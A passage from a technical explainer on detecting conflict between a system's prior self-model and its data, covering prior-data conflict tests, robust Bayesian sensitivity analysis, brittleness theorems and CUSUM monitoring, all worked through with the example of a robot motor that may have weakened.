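| Original example | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.067 | −2.98 | 0.003 |
| Noisier readings | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.143 | −1.40 | 0.16 |
| Noisier readings, but more of them | 0.05 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.100 | −2.00 | 0.046 |
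| Wider prior | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.157 | −1.28 | 0.20 |
| Wider prior, many readings | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.150 | −1.33 | 0.18 |

With three times the noise, five readings are too few to reveal the damage, but twelve are just enough to bring p below 0.05. With a prior three times as wide, even a thousand readings barely change p.

Evans and Jang's main theorem explains why. Under fairly general conditions, as data accumulate, Evans and Moshonov's p-value approaches the prior probability of drawing a value at least as improbable as the true one. For a normal prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, this limit is:

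2 × (1 − Φ( |true gain − μ₀| / σ₀ ))

Under the original prior, a gain of 0.80 is four standard deviations from the mean, and the limiting p-value is 0.00006. Under the wider prior, it is 1.33 standard deviations away, and the limiting p-value is 0.18. The test therefore measures how surprising the true value is under the prior. It will usually miss damage that was plausible under the prior, however many readings the robot takes. For example, a motor that has weakened to 0.92 has a limiting p-value of 0.11 under the original prior.

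A missed conflict does less harm when the prior is wide, because the prior has less influence on the estimate. With the wider prior and the same five readings, the posterior mean is 0.816, compared with 0.889 in the original example. The robot would have a fairly good estimate of the gain but no warning that anything had changed. With an infinitely wide prior, the p-value is 1 whatever the data are.

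When the prior is very narrow, the test will detect an error of almost any size given enough readings, so a small p-value doesn't show that the error is large enough to change a decision.

### Checks for more complicated models

A robot's self-model may have hundreds of unknowns and no convenient minimal sufficient statistic. Even where one exists, Evans and Moshonov's p-value can depend on how the statistic is expressed. For example, taking the logarithm of a continuous statistic may change the p-value. Three other checks avoid some of these difficulties. All three can reproduce p = 0.003 for the motor, so the choice between them matters mainly in larger models.

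**Prior-to-posterior divergence.** Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, measure how far the data move the system's beliefs. One version of their check uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL(y) = ∫ p(g | y) log[ p(g | y) / p(g) ] dg

For the motor, this divergence is 2.60. It would still have been 0.13 if the readings had averaged exactly 1.0, because any data narrow the posterior. To test whether 2.60 is unusually large, one draws a gain from the prior, simulates five readings with that gain, updates the prior and calculates the divergence, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated divergences at least as large as 2.60.

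The check needs only the prior, the posterior and a way to simulate data. It doesn't require identifying a sufficient statistic, and rescaling the data doesn't change the result. It also doesn't need a "non-informative" prior as a neutral reference, which several other methods require and which can be hard to define. In large models the repeated updating takes a lot of computation, so Nott and colleagues suggest approximating the posteriors.

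Divergence checks can give odd results with counts. Suppose a system has a uniform prior for its success rate and succeeds in all 100 trials. Evans and Moshonov's check gives p = 1, because a uniform prior makes every number of successes equally likely. A version of the divergence check based on the largest increase in belief gives p = 2/101, or about 0.02. Nott and colleagues themselves call this behaviour strange for a uniform prior.

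**Score tests on an expanded prior.** If engineers suspect a particular kind of error, they can design a check for it. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, embed the prior in a larger family p(g | γ), where the setting γ = γ₀ gives back the original prior. They then calculate how quickly the probability of the data changes as γ moves away from γ₀:

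S(y) = d/dγ log p(y | γ), at γ = γ₀

Under mild conditions, S(y) is also the posterior average of the rate at which log p(g | γ) changes with γ. S(y) is large if the posterior lies in a tail of the prior and changing γ would raise the prior there. The p-value again comes from comparing S(y) with its values on data simulated from the original prior.

The choice of family determines what the test can detect. If γ is the variance of the motor's prior, the test responds equally to gains that are too high and too low, and p is 0.003. If γ shifts the mean downwards, the test detects only a loss of strength, and p falls to 0.0014. This one-sided test would be reasonable for a fault that can only weaken the motor, but engineers should choose the direction before seeing the readings.

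Nott and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a model with three unknown probabilities that add up to one. Under the original prior, the three were likely to be about equal. One expansion gave the prior heavier tails, and the other shifted probability towards the first outcome. They simulated conflicts of both kinds, with 500 datasets at each of 21 settings. The check built from the matching expansion detected each kind of conflict more often. An engineer who guesses the wrong kind of error may therefore miss a conflict that another check would have found.

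They also applied the method to an experiment in which three detectors counted photons. The prior assumed a symmetric apparatus, although the real one was deliberately asymmetric. With counts of 180, 31 and 30, the check gave p = 0.00004. When they used the correct geometry, p rose to 0.56. They used counts about a tenth as large as those in the real experiment so that the prior would still have some influence.

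**Node-splitting.** In a model with many parts, an overall p-value can show that something is wrong without showing where. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, describe a method that locates the disagreement. They draw the model as a network whose nodes are the data and the unknowns. To test an unknown g, they divide the evidence about it into two independent groups, a and b, and estimate g separately from each. If both estimates have roughly symmetric, single-peaked distributions, the p-value is:

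p = 2 × min{ P(gₐ > g_b), P(gₐ < g_b) }

For the motor, one group is the prior and the other is the five readings. The difference between their estimates has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.067, so p is 0.003, as before. In a robot arm, one could compare an elbow motor's gain measured by a sensor on the joint with the gain inferred from camera images of the gripper. Repeating this at each joint would show where the two kinds of evidence disagree.

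Presanis and colleagues apply the method to a model of HIV among women attending prenatal clinics, which combines 12 sources of data. One source directly measures the share of infected women who inject drugs and already have a diagnosis, which is 12 out of 15. The other sources provide indirect evidence about this share, because the model links it to quantities they measure. Node-splitting compares the direct and indirect estimates, and the researchers set up such a comparison for each source.

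For an unknown with a few possible values, they calculate the probability that the two groups of evidence agree. Their example is a disease test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the disease is very rare, a positive result conflicts with the prior, but the probability of agreement is still 0.1. A single alarm from an equally accurate fault detector would be similarly weak evidence that a prior belief in a healthy joint was wrong.

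Each group of evidence without a prior of its own needs a reference prior that has little effect on the result, and this can be hard to find. Testing many nodes also produces false alarms. If an intact robot has 20 joints and an engineer tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Recent methods and software

Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, combine score tests with node-splitting. Their method has four steps:

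1. Leave out one source of data and fit the rest of the model.
2. Draw many plausible values of the parameters that link the two parts. For each draw, fit the part that was left out and take one value from its posterior.
3. Calculate a score for each posterior value and compare it with scores simulated from the prior, which gives one p-value per draw.
4. Combine these p-values, allowing for the fact that they are not independent.

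In a simulation with five groups of ten observations, Yang and colleagues moved the mean of one group to 15, three times the standard deviation the model assumed between groups. Ordinary node-splitting gave p = 0.057 for that group, while the new method gave 0.020 or 0.062, depending on how they combined the p-values. With the mean at 20, all three results were 0.003 or 0.004. They don't present this as an improvement on node-splitting, which works well in such a simple model.

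The new method is more useful where node-splitting works poorly. In a model of influenza severity in the UK, some parts had too little data to determine their unknowns, so the posteriors had several peaks and were hard to compare. The new method still produced results, and the strongest evidence of conflict involved intensive-care data for people aged 65 and over. The method doesn't show whether the data, a prior or another assumption is at fault, and it needs many more model fits than node-splitting.

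Its results are also hard to turn into a yes-or-no decision. Earlier work proposed treating combined p-values below 0.25 as some evidence of conflict. Yang and colleagues simulated two influenza datasets that contained no conflict. With one of their two ways of combining p-values, 7 of the 40 results were below 0.25, though none was below 0.17. They recommend comparing results across the parts of a model and looking at the full spread of p-values instead of relying on a fixed threshold.

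For simple models, software now makes these checks easy to run. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, presents an R package for clinical trials that reports five measures of conflict. For the motor, Penn's formulas give the following:

| Measure | Value for the motor |
|---|---|
| Box's p-value, applied to a summary of the data | 0.003 |
| The same p-value in bits, −log₂(p) | 8.4 |
| Distance from the prior mean, in prior standard deviations | 4.0 |
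| Divergence between the prior and the data's own estimate | 10.0 |
| Overlap between the two (1 means identical) | 0.11 |

All five look alarming, but Penn warns that they are not independent evidence. Each depends on the distance between the prior mean and the data's estimate, relative to their spreads, so an operator who sees five warnings should count them as one.

By default, the package treats both the prior and the estimate from the data as normal, which can cause false alarms in small samples. Suppose a system's prior for its success rate is Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and it succeeds in nine of ten trials. The normal approximation gives p = 0.025, a conflict at the usual 5% level, but the exact calculation gives p = 0.099. The approximation goes wrong because it estimates the noise from the observed rate, which makes the noise look too small when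 that rate is close to 0 or 1.

With this prior and ten trials, the approximation would signal a conflict after 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes. Those results have a combined probability of 9.9% when the prior is correct, so the false alarm rate is about twice the intended 5%. The package's `exact = TRUE` option uses the exact distribution for a beta prior with success counts and for some other common combinations. Penn doesn't report how often the default checks raise false alarms.

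Continuous readings can cause a similar problem. The default, which Penn describes as exact for a normal prior and continuous data, is exact only if the noise level is known. If a robot has a very narrow prior and estimates the noise from the same five readings, a nominal 5% test will raise a false alarm about 12% of the time. Evans and Moshonov show how to treat the noise level as a second unknown, which gives a t distribution, with heavier tails.

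### Gelman's objection

Andrew Gelman raised the objection mentioned earlier to the term "prior-data conflict". In *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, he says the conflict is between a prior model of past information and a data model of the new observations.

Gelman's numerical example combines a Normal(0, 1) prior with a Normal(10, 1) likelihood, which would come from one observation of 10 with a noise standard deviation of 1. The posterior is Normal(5, 0.7), and the calculation produces no warning. Yet the observation is 7.1 predictive standard deviations from the prior's predictive mean of 0. Gelman concludes that the prior model, the data model or both must be wrong.

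He adds that a posterior predictive check, which compares the data with new data simulated from the posterior, would reveal the problem. In his example, the observation is still 4.1 standard deviations from the posterior prediction. But the same check would miss the weakened motor. Under the posterior, the average of five new readings should be about 0.889 with an sd of 0.056, so the observed 0.80 is only 1.6 standard deviations away (p = 0.11). Yang and colleagues explain that posterior predictive checks are conservative because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. The prior predictive check is therefore better for detecting an outdated prior.

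Gelman's example is a dispute over reading scores in Mississippi, which rose strikingly after a change in education policy. Many earlier reports of dramatic gains in education had turned out to be artefacts of selection or data manipulation. That record is a reason to doubt the new result only if the Mississippi policy resembles the earlier ones, and it may not. It could also be wrong to treat the scores as unbiased evidence for the result, and critics asked whether holding weaker pupils back had changed who took the test.

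In the motor example, the corresponding assumptions are that the motor hasn't changed and that the sensor is accurate. Evans and Moshonov check the data model before the prior. This partly answers Gelman's objection, because it can rule out some faults in the data model, though not a constant sensor error.

The same error can appear in either the prior or the data model. In the photon experiment, Nott and colleagues first put the symmetry of the apparatus into the prior. They then changed coordinates to make the calculation easier, which moved this mistaken assumption into the data model.

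Gelman's objection affects how an operator should respond to the p-value, though the p-value itself stays the same. A result of 0.003 is a reason to check both the motor and the sensor before overwriting the prior. If a second, independent sensor also reads about 0.80, the motor has probably weakened. If it reads about 1.0, the old prior may still be right, and the first sensor is more likely to be at fault. Gelman also suggests replacing one or both normal distributions with t distributions, which allow for more extreme values. He accepts changing the model after seeing a conflict, as long as the analyst discloses the change.

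## Measuring how far a decision depends on the prior

The weakened motor's readings contradict its prior (p = 0.003), but this doesn't always change what the robot should do. For example, a load that needs very little strength is safe to lift under almost any prior. To find out whether a decision depends on the prior, one can recompute the conclusion under each of several reasonable priors and report the range of results. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, which include the data model as well as the prior.

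### The lifting decision under three priors

Suppose the operator lets the robot lift a certain load only if the motor's gain is at least 95% likely to exceed 0.85. The prior still has a mean of 1.0, but the engineers aren't sure how wide it should be, so they try three different standard deviations. The table gives the results for five readings that average 0.80 and, for comparison, five that average 0.99.

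| Prior sd | Posterior mean, readings at 0.80 | Probability of a safe lift | Posterior mean, readings at 0.99 | Probability of a safe lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.95 | nearly 1 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.994 | above 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.990 | above 0.999 |

With readings at 0.80, the robot would lift under the narrowest prior and refuse under the other two. The decision changes at a prior sd of about 0.044. At an sd of 0.04, the probability is 98% and the robot lifts, while at 0.05 it is 88% and the robot refuses. Few engineers could justify choosing one of these sds over the other. With readings at 0.99, the choice of prior hardly matters.

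The comparison doesn't show which prior is right. If the true gain is 0.80, the robot should refuse, but it can't determine the true gain from the table. The table shows only that the robot's answer depends on the assumed width of the prior.

### Allowing for priors of other shapes

All three priors are normal with a peak at 1.0. A motor that might be damaged could call for a different shape, such as a tall peak at 1.0 with a small lump of probability much lower down. The ε-contamination class includes such shapes:

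π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the original prior, ε is the share of it that the engineers doubt, and q is any distribution from a set they choose. With ε = 0.05, they keep 95% of the original prior and give the other 5% to q.

If q can be anything, the class contains infinitely many priors, but only a few of them matter for the bounds. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the class as all the averages of priors that each put the whole share ε on a single value. A posterior probability reaches its minimum and maximum at these single-value priors. The probability that a lift is safe is lowest when all of ε is on the unsafe gain that best explains the readings, and highest when all of ε is on the safe gain that best explains them.

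Peter Huber published the resulting formulas in 1973, and Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give a proof. Let P be the probability of a safe lift under π₀, and let e = ε / (1 − ε). Let r(unsafe) be the highest likelihood of the readings at any unsafe gain, divided by their prior predictive density under π₀. Let r(safe) be the same ratio for safe gains. Then:

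lowest probability = P / (1 + e × r(unsafe))

highest probability = (P + e × r(safe)) / (1 + e × r(safe))

For the motor with a prior sd of 0.05 and readings at 0.80, P is 0.88. The best unsafe gain is 0.80, which gives r(unsafe) = 127.7. The best safe gain is at the limit of 0.85, which gives r(safe) = 68.4. With ε = 0.05, the probability of a safe lift could be from 0.11 to 0.97.

A wide range can still settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. With ε = 0.01, the range is 0.38 to 0.93. No prior in the class reaches the 95% threshold, so the robot should refuse. With ε = 0.05, the range includes 95%, so the class alone doesn't settle the decision.

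One response is to act only if the lowest probability is high enough. This is sensible when refusing a lift does little harm and dropping a load does a lot. The robot need not refuse every lift under this rule. With readings at 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the lowest probability is 0.9994, and the robot could go on lifting until the engineers doubted roughly 82% of the prior.

Another response is to collect more data. If the robot took 100 readings and they still averaged 0.80, the highest probability at ε = 0.05 would fall from 0.97 to 0.002.

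### Choosing the set of priors

A third way to narrow the range is to restrict q. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out ranges for contaminations with a single peak, and for those that are also symmetric. Moreno, Martinez and Cano discuss contaminations that must give certain regions the same probability as π₀ does. DeRoberts and Hartigan, in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, use a different kind of set, which contains every prior between a lower and an upper bound. Applied to the motor with readings at 0.80, these restrictions give very different answers:

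| Set of priors | Lowest probability of a safe lift | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1.0, sd from 0.025 to 0.25 | 0.16 | nearly 1 |
| 5% contamination, any q | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 5% contamination, q symmetric with a single peak at 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 5% contamination, q gives gains below 0.85 the same probability as π₀ | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Original density multiplied by between 1 and 2 at each gain | 0.78 | 0.94 |

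The last two sets make the lift look fairly safe because their definitions almost rule out damage. The original prior gives gains below 0.85 a probability of only 0.13%. One set requires q to keep that probability, and the other lets it roughly double at most. Neither set includes the prior of an engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the motor has broken.

Symmetry is also hard to justify here, because it makes a gain of 1.2 as probable as one of 0.8, and damage seldom makes a motor stronger. A restriction on q should be based on knowledge of how the machine can fail, and a narrow range is not evidence that the restriction was right.

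The same construction works for the data model. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) mixes an assumed likelihood with an arbitrary second distribution to allow for a data model that is only approximately correct. For the robot, the second distribution could represent occasional sensor dropouts.

### Small changes to the prior

Global methods like these need a set of priors and sometimes a difficult optimisation. Local methods are usually easier to compute because they measure only how fast the conclusion changes under small changes to the prior.

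Suppose the prior moves slightly from π₀ towards some q. Let m be the prior predictive density of the data under π₀ and m_q the same density under q. After the data, the weight on q is no longer ε but:

ε × m_q / ((1 − ε) × m + ε × m_q)

If q predicted the data much better than π₀ did, a tiny prior weight on q becomes a large posterior weight. For the motor with readings at 0.80, the best possible q puts all its probability on a gain of 0.80, and m_q / m is 127.7. A contamination of 1% then has a posterior weight of 56%. With readings at 0.99, the largest possible ratio is 1.5, and a prior weight of 1% rises only to about 1.5%.

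The rate of change of P at ε = 0 follows from this formula:

rate = (m_q / m) × (P_q − P)

Here P_q is the probability of a safe lift if q alone is the prior. In the motor's worst case, the rate is 127.7 × (0 − 0.88) ≈ −112. At a contamination of 0.1%, this predicts a fall of 0.11, close to the exact fall of 0.10. At 1%, it predicts a fall of 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, and the exact fall is 0.49. A local measure can therefore show that a conclusion is fragile, but it can badly misestimate the effect of a realistic change.

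One can also mix priors by multiplying them, which gives a new prior proportional to π₀^(1 − ε) × q^ε. *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) studies small changes of both kinds and measures their effect with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Why conflict tends to bring sensitivity

The ratio m_q / m links sensitivity to conflict because, when the data conflict with the prior π₀, they are improbable under it, so m is small and some other prior will have predicted them far better. Al-Labadi and Evans use this to argue that conclusions are robust to small changes in the prior when there is no conflict, but may not be when there is. They measure conflict with the Evans and Moshonov p-value and sensitivity with the largest possible m_q / m. The table shows their examples alongside the motor example.

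| Data | Prior | Conflict p-value | Largest m_q / m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readings averaging 0.26 | Normal, mean 0.5, sd 1 | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| 20 readings averaging 4.09 | Same | 0.0005 | 2,097 |
| 3 successes in 20 trials | Success rate, mean 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 17 successes in 20 trials | Same | 0.000006 | 46,396 |
| Motor, 5 readings averaging 0.99 | Normal, mean 1.0, sd 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Motor, 5 readings averaging 0.80 | Same | 0.003 | 128 |

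For normal priors and readings, the connection is explicit. If z is the distance used in the conflict test, then:

largest m_q / m = √(1 + precision of the readings / precision of the prior) × exp(z² / 2)

The second factor depends only on the conflict, and for the motor it is 85. The first factor grows with the number of readings even without a conflict, so a large ratio doesn't prove that there is one. After 500 readings that averaged exactly 1.0, for example, the first factor would be 11.2.

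The worst q is also unrealistic, since it puts all its probability on exactly the average that the robot later observed. Al-Labadi and Evans also calculated the ratio for a selection of ordinary normal distributions. It never exceeded 1.4 in their first example but reached 261 in the second, so the difference between the two examples doesn't depend on the extreme choice of q.

They recommend basing conclusions on the relative belief ratio, a value's posterior density divided by its prior density. The value with the highest ratio is the one whose probability the data raised by the largest factor. For the motor, that value is 0.80 under all three priors, because the prior cancels out of the comparison when there is only one unknown. They also prove that, among intervals with the same probability of at least one half, those built from the values with the highest ratios have the most stable posterior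 probability. They acknowledge that even the most stable interval can be unstable in a conflict. A robot that must decide whether a lift is 95% likely to be safe also still needs a posterior probability, which depends on the prior.

### Power-scaling

Many models have no formula for the posterior, and refitting them under dozens of priors takes time. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) offers a check that normally needs only one fit. The check raises the prior to a power α and measures how the posterior changes. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. Raising a normal prior to the power α keeps its mean the same and divides its standard deviation by √α. The check then does the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like adding or removing observations.

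The method starts from a list of values drawn from the original posterior, which most Bayesian software produces anyway. To strengthen or weaken the prior, it gives each drawn value g a weight:

w = p(g)^(α − 1)

With α above 1, values that the prior favours get more weight. Weighted averages of the same draws then estimate the new posterior. The estimate becomes unreliable if a few draws carry most of the weight, so the method uses values of α close to 1, smooths the largest weights and warns the user when they remain unstable. The R package priorsense does this automatically.

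The motor example is simple enough to calculate exactly, even for large changes in α. The table shows the posterior mean and the probability of a safe lift, with a prior standard deviation of 0.05 and readings at 0.80.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior scaled | 0.857 and 0.57 | 0.889 and 0.88 | 0.923 and 0.996 |
| Likelihood scaled | 0.923 and 0.97 | 0.889 and 0.88 | 0.857 and 0.61 |

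Strengthening the prior raises the mean and strengthening the likelihood lowers it, which Kallioinen and colleagues treat as a sign that the prior and the data conflict. If only the likelihood has much effect, the data dominate, as intended with most default priors. If the prior has a strong effect and the likelihood a weak one, the data contain little information compared with the prior.

To measure the movement, they compare the original and scaled posteriors using a distance measure that ranges from 0 to 1, and calculate how fast the distance grows per doubling of α. They suggest treating a growth rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, this corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations per doubling. At α = 1, the motor's mean moves at a rate of 0.034 per doubling, which is about one posterior standard deviation. With readings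 at 0.99, it moves by about a twentieth of a posterior standard deviation.

Their example with real data is a regression that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements. They gave every coefficient the same normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimates all looked reasonable. Power-scaling flagged only the coefficient for wrist size, with a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. This happened because wrist size varies much less between people than abdomen size does (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so the wrist coefficient needed a wider prior. After they rescaled the priors to match the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity dropped to zero. A robot that uses one default prior for all its joints could have the same problem.

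Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the alerts stop. They changed the body-fat priors because those priors were accidentally restrictive. If an expert had chosen them from real knowledge, changing them might have been wrong.

Power-scaling can't move the centre of a normal prior, so it wouldn't test the choice to centre the motor's prior on 0.9. It also has no effect on flat priors. Values with zero prior probability still have zero probability at every power, so a prior that excludes damage will continue to exclude it. An ε-contamination class can include priors that give those values positive probability.

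A very confident wrong prior can also be mistaken for weak data. In one simulation, as the conflict between a prior and the data gradually increased, prior sensitivity rose as expected. At one point, though, likelihood sensitivity began to fall because the prior was starting to overwhelm the data. Weak data produces a similar pattern.

### Four combinations of conflict and sensitivity

Conflict and sensitivity often occur together, but Nott and colleagues point out that each can occur without the other. We can illustrate all four combinations with the motor example, using the 95% rule and the three priors from the start.

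| | Decision the same under all three priors | Decision depends on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Readings at 0.99, required gain 0.85: lift | Readings at 0.90, required gain 0.85: get more data or better grounds for the prior |
| Conflict | Readings at 0.80, required gain 0.60: lift, but investigate | Readings at 0.80, required gain 0.85: don't lift, and investigate first |

When there is no conflict and the decision is the same throughout, the robot can use its posterior as it stands.

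Readings at 0.90 are unremarkable under the original prior (p = 0.14), yet the probability of a safe lift is 0.998 with that prior and 0.89 with the widest one. The readings give no sign that the self-model is wrong, but there are too few of them to support the decision without it. In another example, from Kallioinen and colleagues, earlier research puts the rate of a rare event near 1 in 1,000, and a researcher then sees no events in 100 observations from a new population. This result is expected under the prior, but it would also be unsurprising if the rate were several times higher. A system that checks only for conflict between the prior and the data would not detect that it is relying on an untested belief.

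If the load needs a gain of only 0.60, the conflict doesn't affect the decision to lift, because the probability of safety is above 0.999 under all three priors. The conflict is still worth investigating. Nott and colleagues argue that a conflict can expose a flaw in how people set up the model, even when the data outweigh the prior. For a robot, that flaw could matter if the next load is heavier.

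When the prior conflicts with the data and the decision depends on the prior, the posterior is a poor basis for action. Nott and colleagues hold that the right response depends on why the conflict arose, so it makes sense to replace the prior, for instance with a mixture that allows for damage, only after checking the motor and the sensor. In their example, someone finds that an earlier experiment behind the prior was misreported. Correcting the prior is then uncontroversial, even though the new data prompted the check.

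### The brittleness theorems

A more radical criticism is that a broad enough set of models always yields the widest possible range of conclusions. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove this under weak conditions in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, and call such inference brittle.

Their first theorem concerns an ordinary model and prior, a quantity to estimate, and every alternative whose predicted distribution of data is within a small distance of the original's. One distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any permitted distance, however small, and any number of observations, the alternatives produce posterior estimates across the entire range that the original prior allowed, if the measurements are fine enough.

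They illustrate the mechanism by estimating the mean of a distribution from a single measurement of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model has a parameter θ with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and higher values of θ push the distribution towards 1. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5.

The altered model is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 the density in a narrow gap around 0.5 is a billion times lower. The gap is so narrow that the two models give almost the same probability to any event. But the measurement fell inside the gap, so only values of θ above 0.999 can plausibly explain it, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A similar alteration can bring the estimate close to 0.

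The second theorem concerns a prior that people have specified only in part. Suppose they fix the distribution of k features, such as the mean and the variance, and leave everything else open. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), a longer paper by the same researchers, shows that such models can still make the largest possible error after any number of observations. In one example, the prior estimate of a mean is 0.5. After a measurement with precision δ, the highest posterior estimate is at least:

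1 − 4e × (2kδ / e)^(1 / (2k + 1)), where e ≈ 2.718

This bound guarantees an estimate as high as 0.9 only if the measurements are very precise, with δ at about one millionth when k = 1 and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ when k = 3. Estimates from coarser measurements may also be brittle, but the formula doesn't show it.

One could object that nobody would choose these models, because they have a gap exactly where the data turned out to be. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in any robust Bayesian analysis depends on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole approach. The motor's worst contamination also depends on the data, and sits at exactly 0.80. It is more plausible than the gap, though, because a lump of prior probability at a lower gain could represent a known type of damage, while a gap at the observed reading would require a very peculiar sensor fault.

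Another reply is to exclude models that make the observed data very improbable. Owhadi and colleagues tested this by requiring every model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. (This α has nothing to do with power-scaling.) The quantity of interest was the probability of exceeding a threshold, and its highest prior estimate was 0.5. The highest posterior estimate was:

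1 / (1 + 1 / α²)

With α = 1, this stays at 0.5, but every model predicts the data equally well, so nobody can learn anything from them. It rises to 0.8 with α = 2 and 0.99 with α = 10. If the tolerance applies to each observation separately, it compounds, so a 10% tolerance gives 0.72 after 5 observations and 0.99 after 25. They conclude that learning and robustness work against each other, since data can change a conclusion only if some models predict them better than others.

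Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that a small enough change in the prior or the likelihood has a limited effect on the posterior. This doesn't contradict the brittleness theorems, because he measures changes to the likelihood differently. Owhadi and colleagues average over all the data that might have occurred, so a narrow gap adds little to the average. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and averages over the parameter. In the example with the gap, the log-likelihood of the observed value changes by about 20.7 for 99.9% of the values of θ, so the change is very large by his measure.

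Sprungk shows that changing the prior can move any posterior probability by at most (2 / Z) × d, where d is the total variation distance between the two priors. If the likelihood is scaled so that its highest value is 1, then 1 / Z equals Al-Labadi and Evans's largest ratio. For the motor with readings at 0.99, a change of 1% in the prior can move any posterior probability by at most 0.03. With readings at 0.80, where the robot most needs a guarantee, the limit is 2.6, which is no use because no probability can move by more than 1.

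The limit also loosens as data accumulate, even though enough data should outweigh a bad prior. Sprungk explains that a change to the prior can be small in total variation and still remove all the probability from a tiny region around the true value. No amount of data can restore that probability, so the posteriors from the original and changed priors concentrate in different places. ε-contamination never removes all the probability from a region, which is why 100 readings were enough to settle the lifting decision.

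How much the theorems matter for a real machine depends partly on how finely it measures. Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, though a very fine digital scale can behave like a continuous one. If the motor's sensor rounds to the nearest 0.01, a data model that makes one observed reading almost impossible must remove up to 4% of the probability at some gains. A few hundred calibration readings on a motor of known gain would reveal a gap that large. If the sensor resolved steps of one millionth, the gap would need to be only 0.0004%, and calibration would be unlikely to find it.

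## Monitoring for change while the system runs

The conflict test on the motor used one batch of five readings. A motor can weaken at any time, so a robot needs a check that keeps running. Repeating the test doesn't work because false alarms accumulate. If an intact robot runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 100 separate batches, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

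Pooling all the readings so far and testing again after each new one has a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they computed it once, but when they recomputed it after every new observation, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Making each test stricter fixes the error rate, but the tests then miss more real changes because the usual corrections don't account for how much data successive tests share.

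Testing each batch separately also discards evidence. Ten batches that each average slightly below 1.0 may all pass, even though together they would be strong evidence of a weak motor.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a procedure that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it along with its main alternatives. It needs the distribution of readings from the intact system, f₀, and from the changed system, f₁. After each reading x, the monitor does the following:

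1. Calculate the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ), which is positive if the changed system explains the reading better.
2. Add ℓ(x) to a running sum, W.
3. If W is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If W has reached the threshold b, raise the alarm.

For the motor, take the old gain as exactly 1.0, the noise sd as 0.10 and the suspected new gain as 0.80. The log-likelihood ratio is then:

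ℓ(x) = 20 × (0.90 − x)

A reading of 0.80 adds 2 nats to the sum, and a reading of 1.00 subtracts 2 nats. The nat is the unit for the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Without the reset, 1,000 readings from an intact motor would bring the sum to about −2,000, and the robot would need about 1,000 readings from the damaged motor to bring it back to zero.

With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, the alarm sounds at the third reading in the earlier example, because the readings 0.71, 0.88 and 0.76 add 3.8, 0.4 and 2.8, bringing the sum to 7.0. In the set with the sensor dropout, the four normal readings keep the sum at zero, but the reading of −0.01 adds 18.2, which is enough to trigger the alarm by itself. CUSUM therefore depends on the data model just as a one-time test does. Engineers could limit how much a single reading can add, but the alarm would then respond slightly more slowly to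 real damage.

### False alarms and delay

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer detection delay, which is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Xie and colleagues give the relationship for independent readings. With a threshold of ln 1000, false alarms on an intact system are at least 1,000 readings apart on average. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately:

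delay ≈ b / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is also the average evidence per reading after the change. For normal noise, D is the squared drop in gain divided by 2 × 0.10².

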